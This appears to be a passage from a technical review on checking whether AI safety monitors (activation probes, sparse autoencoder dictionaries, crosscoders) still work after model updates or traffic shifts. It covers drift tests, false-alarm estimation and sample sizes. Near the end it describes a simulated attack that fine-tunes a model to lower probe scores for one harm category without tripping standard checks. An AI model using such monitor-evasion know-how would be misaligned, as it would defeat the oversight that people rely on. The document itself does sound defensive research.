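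Using a dictionary for a larger model may not solve the problem. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares how well dictionaries for an 8B and a 70B model classify text. The 70B dictionary did better than the 8B one on text like its training data, but about the same on other text.

Probes that combine latents also lose accuracy on shifted data, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) investigates why. The probes might have relied on latents that matched the training labels by accident. Removing latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant helped a little, but most of the drop in accuracy remained, which suggests that the relevant latents themselves responded differently to the new data.

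The closest evidence on new templates or scaffolds comes from *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026). Mei and Ma took 1,000 prompts and, keeping the request the same, either added irrelevant context, wrapped the prompt in a new format, or made small edits to words and punctuation. In all 27 dictionaries they tested, added context and wrappers changed the latents more than small edits did.

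Mei and Ma also trained linear safety classifiers on the latents of two models, then froze the classifiers. A latent's effect on a classifier's score is its weight times the change in its activation, so a latent with a weight of 1 that moves by 2 affects the score more than one with a weight of 3 that moves by 0.1. The latents that moved most consistently changed the score about twice as much, on average, as those with the largest weights. Twenty of the consistently moving latents accounted for 43% of the total effect in Gemma 3 4B and 56% in Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who rechecks only the most heavily weighted latents could miss the ones that a new template changes.

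Direct tests on agent traffic are scarce. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies dictionaries to complete records of agents at work, but it does so to find behaviours that change during training, not to test labels. It also counts activations only on the agents' own output, leaving out system prompts and tool results, which are much of what a new scaffold adds to the context.

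### Concepts the dictionary never learned

A dictionary learns latents for what is common in its training text, so it can miss features of specialized text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured these gaps on three specialized kinds of text. They trained a small second dictionary on the first one's errors, a − â, and added its output to the original reconstruction. The table gives the unexplained variance before and after this addition.

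| Text | Qwen2.5-7B dictionary | With add-on | Llama 3.1 8B dictionary | With add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 28.1% | 28.1–28.3% | 32.8% | 32.4–32.9% |
| Chemistry | 42.9% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| Russian | 54.5% | 27.5% | 34.3% | 28.7% |
| UN debates | 30.7% | 22.6% | 33.2% | 24.4% |

The Qwen dictionary did nearly twice as badly on Russian as on general text, while the Llama dictionary did only slightly worse. A developer therefore can't assume that a gap in one dictionary exists in another.

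Each add-on had 1,024 latents and left the original ones unchanged, so the old latents kept their meanings. Fine-tuning the whole Qwen dictionary on UN debates reduced unexplained variance on the debates to 15.0%, lower than the add-on achieved, but raised it on general text from 28.1% to 48.5%. Fine-tuning a whole dictionary on new traffic alone may therefore make it worse on old traffic.

Chat formatting can also cause a gap. Developers often train dictionaries on documents joined end to end and cut into fixed blocks, so the model reads each document with unrelated text before it. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead ran each conversation separately in the model's own chat template. On Llama-3.2-3B's chat model, 21.1% of the latents met the paper's standard for high quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two versions of block training. One of those versions used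 the same conversations, so how the text was presented mattered as well as its content.

### Retraining moves latents even if the model stays the same

Some teams track a model's changes by retraining the dictionary after each round of fine-tuning, starting from the previous version, and measuring how far each latent's direction has moved. This measurement doesn't separate movement caused by changes in the model from movement caused by the dictionary's extra training. Training is also sensitive to small differences, and Duan cites earlier evidence that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different latents.

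*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a release of data and code for an anonymous paper, separates drift caused by retraining the dictionary from drift caused by updating the model. As a control, the researchers retrained the original dictionary with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged model, so any movement must come from retraining. If latents turn by an average of 20° after a real update and 19° in the control, retraining alone can account for 95% of the apparent drift.

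The actual result was about that large. At layer 18, the share for one type of dictionary was 95.1%, or 91.3% after adjusting for latents that had stopped changing. The exact share may not carry over to other models, because the model was small and the researchers repeated the dictionary training with different random seeds but not the fine-tuning. Still, a claim that latents have drifted needs this control whenever the dictionary has had further training.

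The findings of Galichin and colleagues, Chopra, and Duan don't have this problem, because all of these researchers kept the dictionary frozen. With a frozen dictionary, running the same text through the same model twice is a simpler control and is enough. When Duan did this, every latent had a correlation of 1 between the two runs.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids comparing two separately trained dictionaries by learning one for both models. It reads the old and new models' activations for the same text, computes a single sparse code f, and rebuilds each activation with its own decoder:

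â_old = W_old f + b_old

â_new = W_new f + b_new

Each latent therefore has two directions, one per model. A latent appears to be specific to the new model if its direction in the old model has a length near zero, and shared by both models if the two lengths are similar.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many apparently new latents are artefacts of training. To keep its code sparse, the original crosscoder penalises each latent by its activation times the sum of the lengths of its directions in the old and new models. If a concept is weaker in the old model, the penalty can shrink the latent's direction there to zero even though the concept is present, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage.

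The other artefact is called latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent apologies in the same way, with a direction of length 1. One shared latent with activation 3 has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two separate latents, one for each model, have a total penalty of 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6. Because the penalty doesn't favour the shared latent, the crosscoder may learn an "old" apology latent and a "new" one even though nothing has changed.

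In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions, the original method found 3,176 latents that seemed specific to the chat model, but most failed a test of whether they were. A different method, BatchTopK, largely fixed both problems. It drops the penalty and allows only a fixed number of active latents on average, so splitting one concept into two latents wastes one of them. Of the chat-specific latents it found, 40% fired mainly on the chat template's special tokens, so a template change is another reason to recheck a dictionary.

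Crosscoders can't show whether labels are still accurate. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an existing latent that has begun to fire in different places. Galichin and colleagues observed the second kind of change.

Crosscoders can also miss small updates. Narrow fine-tuning may change behaviour a great deal while adding little to the reconstruction error, so training favours the many concepts that both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a training term that rewards accurate reconstruction of the difference between the two models' activations. Across ten deliberately altered models, this method found latents that controlled the new behaviour where earlier crosscoders had not, though it only matched a simpler method that uses no dictionary. Finding nothing new with a standard crosscoder after narrow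 fine-tuning is poor evidence that nothing important has changed.

### What a refresh costs

The amount of text needed to refresh a dictionary varies widely. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) covers the most drastic update, switching to a different developer's model, such as from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3 8B.

| Method | Training text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a base dictionary on the chat model (Mistral-7B, 2024) | 5 million tokens | Reconstruction close to that of a dictionary trained on 800 million |
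| Train on separate conversations (Li and colleagues) | 41 million tokens | More high-quality latents than block training |
| Train a crosscoder for two different architectures | 100 million pairs of activations | One dictionary for both models |
| Train a Delta-Crosscoder (Kassem and colleagues) | About 200 million tokens | Finds changes from narrow fine-tuning |
| Train a new dictionary on the chat model (Galichin and colleagues) | 500 million tokens | Unexplained variance about 9% better than with the base dictionary |
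| Add 1,024 latents for one domain (Koriagin and colleagues) | 1 billion tokens | Closes most of the gap on that domain |

These projects used different models and dictionary sizes, so the table is only a rough guide. The 5-million-token result is the most encouraging for developers who update often. The refresh also fixed the frozen dictionaries' poor reconstruction of large activations. But the researchers did not test whether the refreshed latents were as easy to interpret, so a developer would still have to check the labels.

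### A recheck for a dictionary

1. Keep the dictionary frozen. Run the same stored text through the old and new models, and run the old model twice to confirm that the measurement itself adds no drift. If only the traffic has changed, run old and new text through the current model.
2. Measure unexplained variance, spliced loss and the number of active latents separately for each language, template and type of content, including tool results. Report unusually large activations separately instead of discarding them.
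3. List the latents that the safety work relies on and, after a model update, calculate each one's correlation between the two models. Add the latents that moved most, even if they have little weight in any classifier.
4. Test the labels of the listed latents on new text with and without the concept, in every language and format in use. Compare the miss and false-firing rates with those from validation.
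5. For each important concept in the new traffic, check with labelled examples whether any latent detects it. Compare the best latent with a simple probe on the raw activations.
6. If the dictionary needs further training, include old traffic as well as new, and retrain a copy on the unchanged model as a control. Then relabel the latents and repeat the label tests, because a latent that keeps its number may not keep its meaning.

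## Which drift checks work without new labels?

A drift check compares a newer sample with a reference sample and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Nobody has to label the new cases, so an operator can run the check on all traffic. To look for a change in traffic, the operator runs old and new prompts through the same model. After a model update, the operator can run the same stored prompts through the old and new models, so any difference must come from the update.

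### Four standard comparisons

The population stability index, long used in credit scoring, sorts cases into bins. If bin i holds a share pᵢ of the reference sample and qᵢ of the new one, the index is

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The population stability index is 0 when each bin holds the same share of both samples, and many teams treat a value below 0.1 as no meaningful change. For a probe, the natural choice is to bin its scores.

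The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of single numbers without grouping them into bins. Its statistic is the largest difference, over all values s, between the share of old scores at or below s and the share of new scores at or below s. If 60% of old scores and 45% of new scores are at or below 1.2, the statistic is at least 0.15. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. To use the test on activations, an operator runs it once per coordinate and requires a lower p-value for each coordinate before reporting drift.

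Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole vectors. It uses a similarity function k, which is near 1 for two activations close together and near 0 for two far apart:

MMD² = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

If both samples come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To judge whether a result is large, software pools the samples, splits the pool at random many times, and compares the original result with those from the random splits. The amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size.

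The fourth method trains a domain classifier to tell old activations from new ones, using half of each sample, and tests it on the other half. If the samples are the same size, accuracy near 50% means it found no difference. The classifier also ranks the new cases by how unlike the old ones they are, so a reviewer knows which to read first.

### When non-English traffic doubles

Suppose non-English requests rise from 10% of traffic to 20%. With one bin for English and one for everything else, the index is

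(0.2 − 0.1) ln(0.2/0.1) + (0.8 − 0.9) ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.069 + 0.012 = 0.081

This is below 0.1, so it raises no alarm. But suppose the probe misses 20% of harmful requests in English and 60% in other languages, and harmful requests are equally common in both groups. Of every 100 harmful requests, the probe used to miss 18 in English and 6 in other languages. It now misses 16 and 12. The overall miss rate has risen only from 24% to 28%, but misses in other languages have doubled.

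A significance test on the same data would flag the change, because a difference between 10% and 20% has a p-value of about 0.005 with only 200 requests from each period. The index measures the size of a change, and the p-value measures how unlikely a change that large would be by chance, so neither measures how much the change matters. An operator can avoid the problem in this example by tracking each language's share separately and setting a limit on its relative growth.

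The difficulty remains even if the probe's scores are binned. If normally distributed benign scores all rise by 0.3 standard deviations, a false-positive rate of 1% becomes 2.1%, but the index is at most 0.09. Very few scores lie near a strict threshold, so doubling the number above it adds very little to the index.

### How the methods compare

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these kinds of test on two collections of small images. They simulated ten kinds of shift, such as added noise, rotation and the removal of one class, and varied the strength of the shift and the share of images affected. The table gives the fraction of shifts each method detected at the 5% significance level.

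| What the test compared | Test | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image classifier's output probabilities | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The classifier's final choices only | Chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Images compressed by an untrained network | Maximum mean discrepancy | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Images, using a domain classifier | Accuracy above chance | 21% | 51% | 67% |

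The best method used the output probabilities of the classifier already in service. Its predicted labels alone were much less useful, which suggests that an operator should store a probe's scores as well as its flags. The domain classifier did badly on small samples, partly because half of the data goes into training it.

All the methods had trouble detecting shifts that affected few cases. When only 10% of the images had changed, the best method detected a quarter of the shifts using 100 images and 54% using 1,000. A new kind of attack would usually make up far less than 10% of traffic.

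Rabanser and colleagues also found real shifts that did no harm. The standard training and test sets for handwritten digits differed clearly, apparently because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right, but the digit classifier handled both. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, they suggest labelling the new cases that the domain classifier ranks as most unlike the old. This requires some new labels, but far fewer than a random check of the whole stream.

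The percentages won't apply to probes, because they come from image classifiers with ten outputs and a probe has one. The ordering is still plausible, because a tool's own output changes only when something that affects the tool has changed.

### Activations, latents or scores

A test on raw activations can detect many kinds of change, including movement at right angles to the probe's weights, which doesn't affect any score. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions, the average benign activation moved almost entirely at right angles to the weights, so such a test would have raised an alarm. Most new topics and writing styles would probably trigger one too.

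Researchers have begun to run such tests on language models. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a monitor for models that choose between listed options. It averages the last layer's activations over the input and measures the distance from that average to the nearest examples in a reference pool. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, developed a nearest-neighbour test for samples of very different sizes, which suits a small reference set and a large stream. It pools the two samples and counts the reference points whose nearest neighbour is also a reference point. If the new data lie elsewhere, that count is higher than expected by chance. They used the test to detect hallucinations, by comparing a model's activations on a prompt with those on its response.

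When a drift check tests dictionary latents, an alarm comes with a description of what changed. *LatentDiff* (2026) compares two image collections by measuring how much the distribution of each latent's activations differs between them, then lists the concepts that are more common in one collection. An operator could compare last month's prompts with this month's in the same way, and might learn that latents for medical text have become more active.

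Testing all 16,384 latents in a dictionary at a 5% significance level would produce about 819 false alarms when nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a latent counts as changed only if its p-value is below about 0.000003. If a latent used to fire on 10% of prompts and now fires on 20%, a single uncorrected test needs about 200 prompts from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The corrected test needs about 770. Latents that fire on one prompt in 10,000, which may include the ones most relevant to safety, require far more prompts. An operator can reduce the number of tests, and so the prompts needed, by choosing a short list of important latents in advance. The labels may be wrong after a model update, so this method is better suited to traffic changes.

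Tests on the tool's own scores ignore most irrelevant change and need only one comparison, but they can't explain an alarm. It makes sense to set alarms on the scores and use latents or a domain classifier to investigate. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, similarly combines several levels. Its measure of overall text drift can't show whether a shift matters for safety, so it adds monitors for the classifier's uncertainty, its estimates of toxic risk and the risk of missed toxic content.

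The choice of test matters even for scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is most sensitive in the middle of a distribution, according to DataEval, but a probe's threshold is usually far out in the upper tail. Suppose the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3% and the distribution of scores below the threshold keeps its shape. The largest gap between the two periods' cumulative distributions is then about 0.02, and the test needs roughly 9,200 scores from each period to detect it. The Anderson–Darling test gives the tails more weight, so it should need fewer scores.

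### Estimating the false-positive rate after an update

Shire and Kim built a check for the quantity an operator cares about, the false-positive rate at the threshold in use. It takes the benign prompts that originally set the threshold and scores them with the same frozen probe on the old and new models. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the old scores, μ₁ and σ₁ those of the new scores, and Q(z) the share of a standard normal distribution above z. The check computes

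G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

G estimates the new false-positive rate divided by the old one. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5, the same cutoffs that define damage. In the earlier example of a shift of 0.5 with a slight increase in spread, the rate rose from 1% to 4.8%, so G is 4.8, which triggers an alarm.

They tested it on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase of their study, using every layer they had measured instead of only the best one. About two-thirds of the combinations were damaged.

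| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate (G) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | above 89.8% |
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or ended below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule uses old labelled prompts, including harmful ones, but it still misses nearly everything because these updates moved the scores while barely changing their order.

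The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, by contrast, raises alarms over changes too small to count as damage. With 1,000 normally distributed scores from each model, it can detect a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations, which raises a false-positive rate of 1% only to about 1.5%. These false alarms matter more when damage is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 updates are damaging and the table's rates still hold. The estimated-rate check would flag about nine damaging updates and nine harmless ones, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would flag about ten damaging updates and 41 harmless ones.

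Counting how many stored prompts now reach the threshold works about as well as computing G. The count assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, but with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, only about ten prompts would reach the threshold. G uses all 1,000 scores but assumes they are normally distributed. Both checks take little compute, so a developer can run both and look more closely if the results disagree.

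The check did worse on some updates than it did overall. When Qwen2.5-7B went from base to chat model, an average of 3.2 of the 15 layers were damaged and the check flagged only one. When Shire and Kim shifted all the scores artificially, it still flagged 95.1% of damaged cases but cleared only 56.8% of undamaged ones. On their own nine fine-tuned models it did better than in the table, flagging 95.9% of damaged cases and clearing 98.8% of undamaged ones.

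When this check is run on stored prompts, it can detect only changes in the model. If only the traffic has changed, the stored prompts get the same scores as before, so G is 1 however badly the probe handles the new traffic. To detect a change in traffic, the operator needs recent prompts that someone has confirmed are benign.

The share of live traffic that the probe flags roughly approximates its false-positive rate, since nearly all traffic is benign. Take the earlier example of a probe with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, it flags about 1.1% of requests. If a wave of attacks raises the harmful share to 2%, it flags about 2.6%, even though its error rates haven't changed. Reading a sample of the flagged requests would show whether the extra ones are attacks or false alarms.

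### Average thresholded confidence

Another way to estimate a tool's error rate without new labels is to use its confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use labelled validation data to choose a confidence cutoff so that the share of cases below it equals the error rate. If a classifier gets 80 of 1,000 validation cases wrong, the cutoff is the confidence level with 80 cases below it, though these needn't be the 80 it got wrong. If 15% of new, unlabelled cases fall below the same cutoff, the estimated error rate on the new cases is 15%.

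Across many image and text datasets, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It works when a shift brings in more cases of the kind the classifier already found difficult and was unsure about. If the classifier is confidently wrong about the new cases, the method will underestimate the error rate.

When Shire and Kim adapted the method to a probe's threshold, it flagged fewer than half of the damaged cases. Yet it ranked damaged cases above undamaged ones slightly better than G did (AUROC 0.965 against 0.952), so its main problem was the cutoff for raising an alarm. A drift check, like the probe it monitors, can rank cases well and still have a badly placed threshold.

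### Similar activations and confident scores

Developers sometimes compare two models with centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly they represent the same prompts. Let X and Y hold the old and new activations, one row per prompt, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of activations are identical apart from a shift, a rotation (or reflection) and a change of overall scale.

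All three can ruin a frozen probe. Adding the same vector v to every activation changes every probe score by w·v, but the alignment stays at exactly 1 because subtracting the means removes v. A rotation also leaves the alignment at 1, but it can turn the signal away from the direction the probe reads.

The update from the Llama 3 8B base model to Llama 3.1 shows the first problem. Shire and Kim found an alignment of at least 0.993 at every layer they measured, but the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled. When Mistral-7B went from base to chat model, the rate rose 17-fold, but the lowest alignment was still 0.918. A developer who approved updates with an alignment above 0.9 would have approved both of these.

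The probe's own confidence can mislead too. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* adds simulated drift to embeddings (activations that summarise a whole text) and tests a toxicity classifier on them. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier's confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its errors. Confidence depends on how far a score lies from the decision boundary, in either direction, and random noise pushes many scores to the wrong side without bringing them closer to the boundary.

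The result shows that this failure is possible, but not that ordinary updates cause it. The paper cautions that its simulated drift may not resemble a real update. It also says the classifier failed when drift turned the embeddings by about 1°, which seems inconsistent with its formula for random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a typical length of about 0.6, and adding it to an embedding of length 1 turns the embedding by about 31°.

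DataEval recommends monitoring confidence to avoid alarms about irrelevant changes, such as different lighting in photographs, but warns that this will miss confident errors. A fall in confidence is therefore a reason to investigate, while steady confidence is weak evidence that a probe still works.

### Watching a stream continuously

An ordinary test has a 5% false-alarm rate if an operator runs it once. If the operator runs it on fresh data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Dividing the 5% among the tests keeps the overall rate down but makes each test less able to detect real changes. Sequential tests let an operator check after every case while keeping the overall false-alarm rate within a chosen limit.

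Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use a betting scheme called a conformal test martingale. It works as follows:

1. Give each new case a score for how unusual it is, such as its distance from the nearest training example.
2. Find its rank among all the cases so far, as a number p between 0 and 1. If the order of the cases is random, every value of p is equally likely.
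3. Start with a capital of 1 and bet against that. A bet on high ranks multiplies the capital by 1 + (p − 0.5), so a rank of 0.9 multiplies it by 1.4 and a rank of 0.2 by 0.7.
4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches a limit c.

If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. Setting the alarm at 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to at most 1%, no matter how long the test runs. After a change that makes cases more unusual, the capital can grow quickly. Fourteen ranks of 0.9 in a row would take it from 1 to 111.

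In one experiment, Vovk and colleagues trained models on white wines and then switched to red ones. A drift check based on nearest distance, which uses no labels, typically raised an alarm after 29 red wines. Checks based on prediction errors, which require labels, needed between 55 and 720 red wines. The label-free check was faster because it responds to any change in the inputs, including harmless ones.

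A long quiet period makes this test slower, because the capital shrinks and must recover before it can reach the limit. The CUSUM procedure solves this by dividing the current capital by its lowest earlier value. Its guarantee is weaker, because false alarms will eventually occur, though on average at least c cases pass before the first one. A service with a million requests a day would need a c in the many millions to keep false alarms rare.

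Real traffic also breaks the assumption of random order even when nothing important has changed. Users ask different things at night and at weekends, and an agent's calls within one task resemble each other. An operator could test one randomly chosen call per task and compare each Monday with earlier Mondays. *SHIFT-JEV* takes a simpler approach, simulating streams without a shift and setting each alarm level so that at most 5% of those streams raise a false alarm. How well that limit holds on real traffic depends on how closely the simulation matches it.

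Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should depend on whether a shift does harm. Their test tracks an error rate and raises an alarm when

L > U + ε

Here U is an upper confidence bound on the error rate at validation, L is a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since deployment, and ε is the increase the operator is willing to accept. L is valid at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it as often as they like. In a test on distorted handwritten digits, with ε at 10 percentage points, only one of the distortions, displacing the digit, consistently raised an alarm. This distortion looks harmless to a person but did the most damage to the classifier.

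This test needs true labels for some of the traffic, though they can arrive late. It also averages over the whole period since deployment. If a false-positive rate is 1% for 90 days and then 5% for ten days, the average is only 1.4%. An operator can catch such changes sooner by starting new tests at regular intervals.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. The method uses labelled validation data to choose a cutoff above which predicted errors are usually real, then tracks the share of new cases above it. It can still work when the second model is quite inaccurate. In the paper's tests on tabular data, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but the cases above the cutoff still included between 40% and 90% of the largest errors.

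Their guarantee against false alarms holds only if correctly handled cases don't start to look like errors more often than they did at validation. The test can also miss harm. If a new kind of attack gets past the probe and the second model also rates it as easy, the share above the cutoff won't rise. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its method detects harmful shifts, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

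### Missed harm

These assumptions are unavoidable. Garg and colleagues proved that one can determine a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data only by assuming enough about the shift to fix the relation between inputs and labels. They also constructed a case in which a covariate shift and a prior shift produce the same unlabelled data but different error rates, so more unlabelled data could not show which shift had occurred.

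A safety probe can therefore miss more harm without any visible sign. The table shows results for the same example probe on a million requests, with its false-positive rate staying at 1%. The operator sees only the total number of flags.

| Situation | Harmful requests | Caught | Missed | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 10,790 |
| The probe now catches only 40% | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 10,390 |
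| Half as many people attack | 500 | 400 | 100 | 10,395 |

Missed requests triple in one case and halve in the other, but the number of flags is almost identical. Reviewing every flagged request wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because reviewers would find 400 harmful ones either way. The remaining 600 or 100 harmful requests are among those the probe passed. A test on the whole stream might reveal them if their activations are unusual, but attackers have a strong incentive to make their requests look ordinary.

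Checking for drift is easier after a model update because old harmful prompts keep their labels. Rerunning them is worthwhile because checks that don't use labels can miss a targeted drop in detection. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update, fine-tuning a model to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm while leaving everything else alone. The attack succeeded in three of five runs for one of the three categories they tried. In those runs, detection in that category fell by at least ten percentage points, and neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated-rate check raised an alarm.

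A set of labelled harmful prompts, with 47 to 99 per category and kept secret from the attacker, exposed all three successful attacks. Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker has yet tried to get around it. It also covers only the categories in the set, so when a new kind of harm appears in traffic, someone has to find and label examples among the requests the probe didn't flag.

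## How many test cases does a recheck need?

The number of cases depends on what the developer wants to claim. A few dozen benign prompts can support the claim that a probe flags at most 5% of benign traffic. Showing that the probe still catches about 80% of attacks takes hundreds of harmful prompts, which are much harder to find.

### The fewest benign cases that can certify a limit

Suppose a developer wants to be confident that a probe's false-positive rate is at most α, and has m benign test scores. The most cautious threshold those scores can support lies just above the highest of them. Let t be the score that a share α of all benign traffic exceeds. The threshold is too low only if all m test scores fall below t. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so if the cases are independent, all of them do with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this risk at or below δ, the developer needs

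(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ,  which means  m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The middle column of the table uses δ = 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence. The last column gives the minimum for a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average.

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Benign cases, 95% confidence | Benign cases, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

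Tong, Feng and Li (2016) derived the formula for classifiers in general, before language-model monitors existed, in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They also tested the simple shortcut of choosing the threshold that flags 5% of the test cases. In about half of 1,000 simulated datasets, the true rate exceeded 5%.

A larger sample allows a lower threshold, which catches more harm. With 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% limit on false alarms, the developer can set the threshold so that four of the prompts trigger an alarm. Shire and Kim set their threshold near the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1% on average. Even if the model never changed, the true rate would lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of such samples.

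The same minimums apply to rechecking a frozen threshold. If 299 benign prompts produce no false alarms, the developer can claim a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. But a probe with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 299 prompts. With 1,000 prompts and up to four false alarms allowed, its chance of passing is still only 44%. The minimum is therefore too few prompts to plan on unless the probe's true rate is far below the limit.

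Gao applies the formula to activation monitors and notes that it assumes the cases are independent draws from the benign population the tool will monitor in deployment, and that the probe's scores are fixed beforehand. A thousand prompts from last year's chat traffic therefore can't be used to certify the probe for a new agent scaffold. The formula also doesn't measure whether the probe detects anything, so a probe that never raises an alarm satisfies any false-alarm limit.

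Statisticians call this kind of guarantee risk control. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions in the table. The weaker one limits the error rate averaged over all the calibration samples a developer might have drawn, so the error rate of any one threshold can exceed the limit. With 19 cases and a threshold just above the highest score, the false-positive rate averages 5% but has a 38% chance of being higher. A developer who will deploy one threshold, perhaps for months, has good reason to collect the extra cases that the stronger version requires.

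Schirmer and colleagues tested both on monitors that watch a response as the model writes it and raise an alarm when a second model's safety score crosses a single threshold. False alarms stayed within the limits on mathematics problems and harmful conversations. The detection rate depended on which safety score the monitor used. A classifier trained for the task caught nearly all the harmful cases in one set of harmful conversations, while the general-purpose Llama Guard caught less than 80% in another.

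### When 23 cases were too few

Gao also tested a monitor on web agents, but with too few cases to certify anything. The agents used customer-management software through a browser in the ST-WebAgentBench benchmark. Before each browser action, the monitor read the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and predicted whether the task would fail. Its AUROC was 0.874, which would be a respectable result in most papers.

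Gao counted cases by task template, because runs built from the same template resemble each other. The calibration set had 23 independent benign templates, but limiting the false-positive rate to 10% requires 29, and limiting it to 5% requires 59. Under a rule fixed in advance, the policy therefore abstained, which amounted to setting an infinite threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao declined to report this as a false-positive rate of zero, because the monitor could not have raised an alarm on any input.

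Counting readings or runs instead of templates would have hidden the problem, because the test data held 2,237 readings from 173 runs but only 28 benign templates. By the same formula, 23 templates would have been enough to certify a limit of about 12%, if an operator had accepted one that loose.

### Noticing that false alarms have doubled

A developer may instead want to know whether the false-positive rate has risen from a known 1% to 2%. Let p₀ be the old rate and p₁ the rate worth noticing. For a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false conclusion and an 80% chance of noticing a real rise (its power), the number of benign prompts is about

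n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

For a rise from 1% to 2%, this gives about 800 prompts. The formula treats the number of alarms as continuous, and an exact calculation gives a number nearer 900. With 900 prompts, a 1% rate produces nine alarms on average, and the developer concludes that the rate has risen if there are 15 or more. That happens about 4% of the time if the rate hasn't changed and about 80% of the time if it has doubled.

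By the same formula, detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 240 prompts, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 8,000. Rechecking a strict threshold therefore takes many prompts, even though a small shift in scores multiplies its false alarms the most.

These figures assume the developer knows the old rate exactly. If the old rate is also an estimate, comparing two separate samples takes about 1,800 prompts from each period. Testing a model update takes fewer prompts, because the developer can run the same ones through both models and count only the verdicts that changed. In the best case, where the update adds false alarms and removes none, about 670 prompts are enough.

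### Measuring missed harm

These benign prompts don't measure how often a probe catches harmful ones. If a probe catches 40 of 50 harmful prompts, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 90%. If it catches 400 of 500, the interval runs from 76% to 83%. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the monitor detected 20 of 38 harmful cases. The interval runs from 36% to 69%, so the data can't show whether the monitor catches most attacks. The same arithmetic applies to a dictionary latent's miss rate measured on 50 texts.

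Small sets of harmful prompts are especially bad for revealing a decline. If the detection rate falls from 80% to 70%, a one-sided test on 50 harmful prompts will detect the drop less than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 120 prompts.

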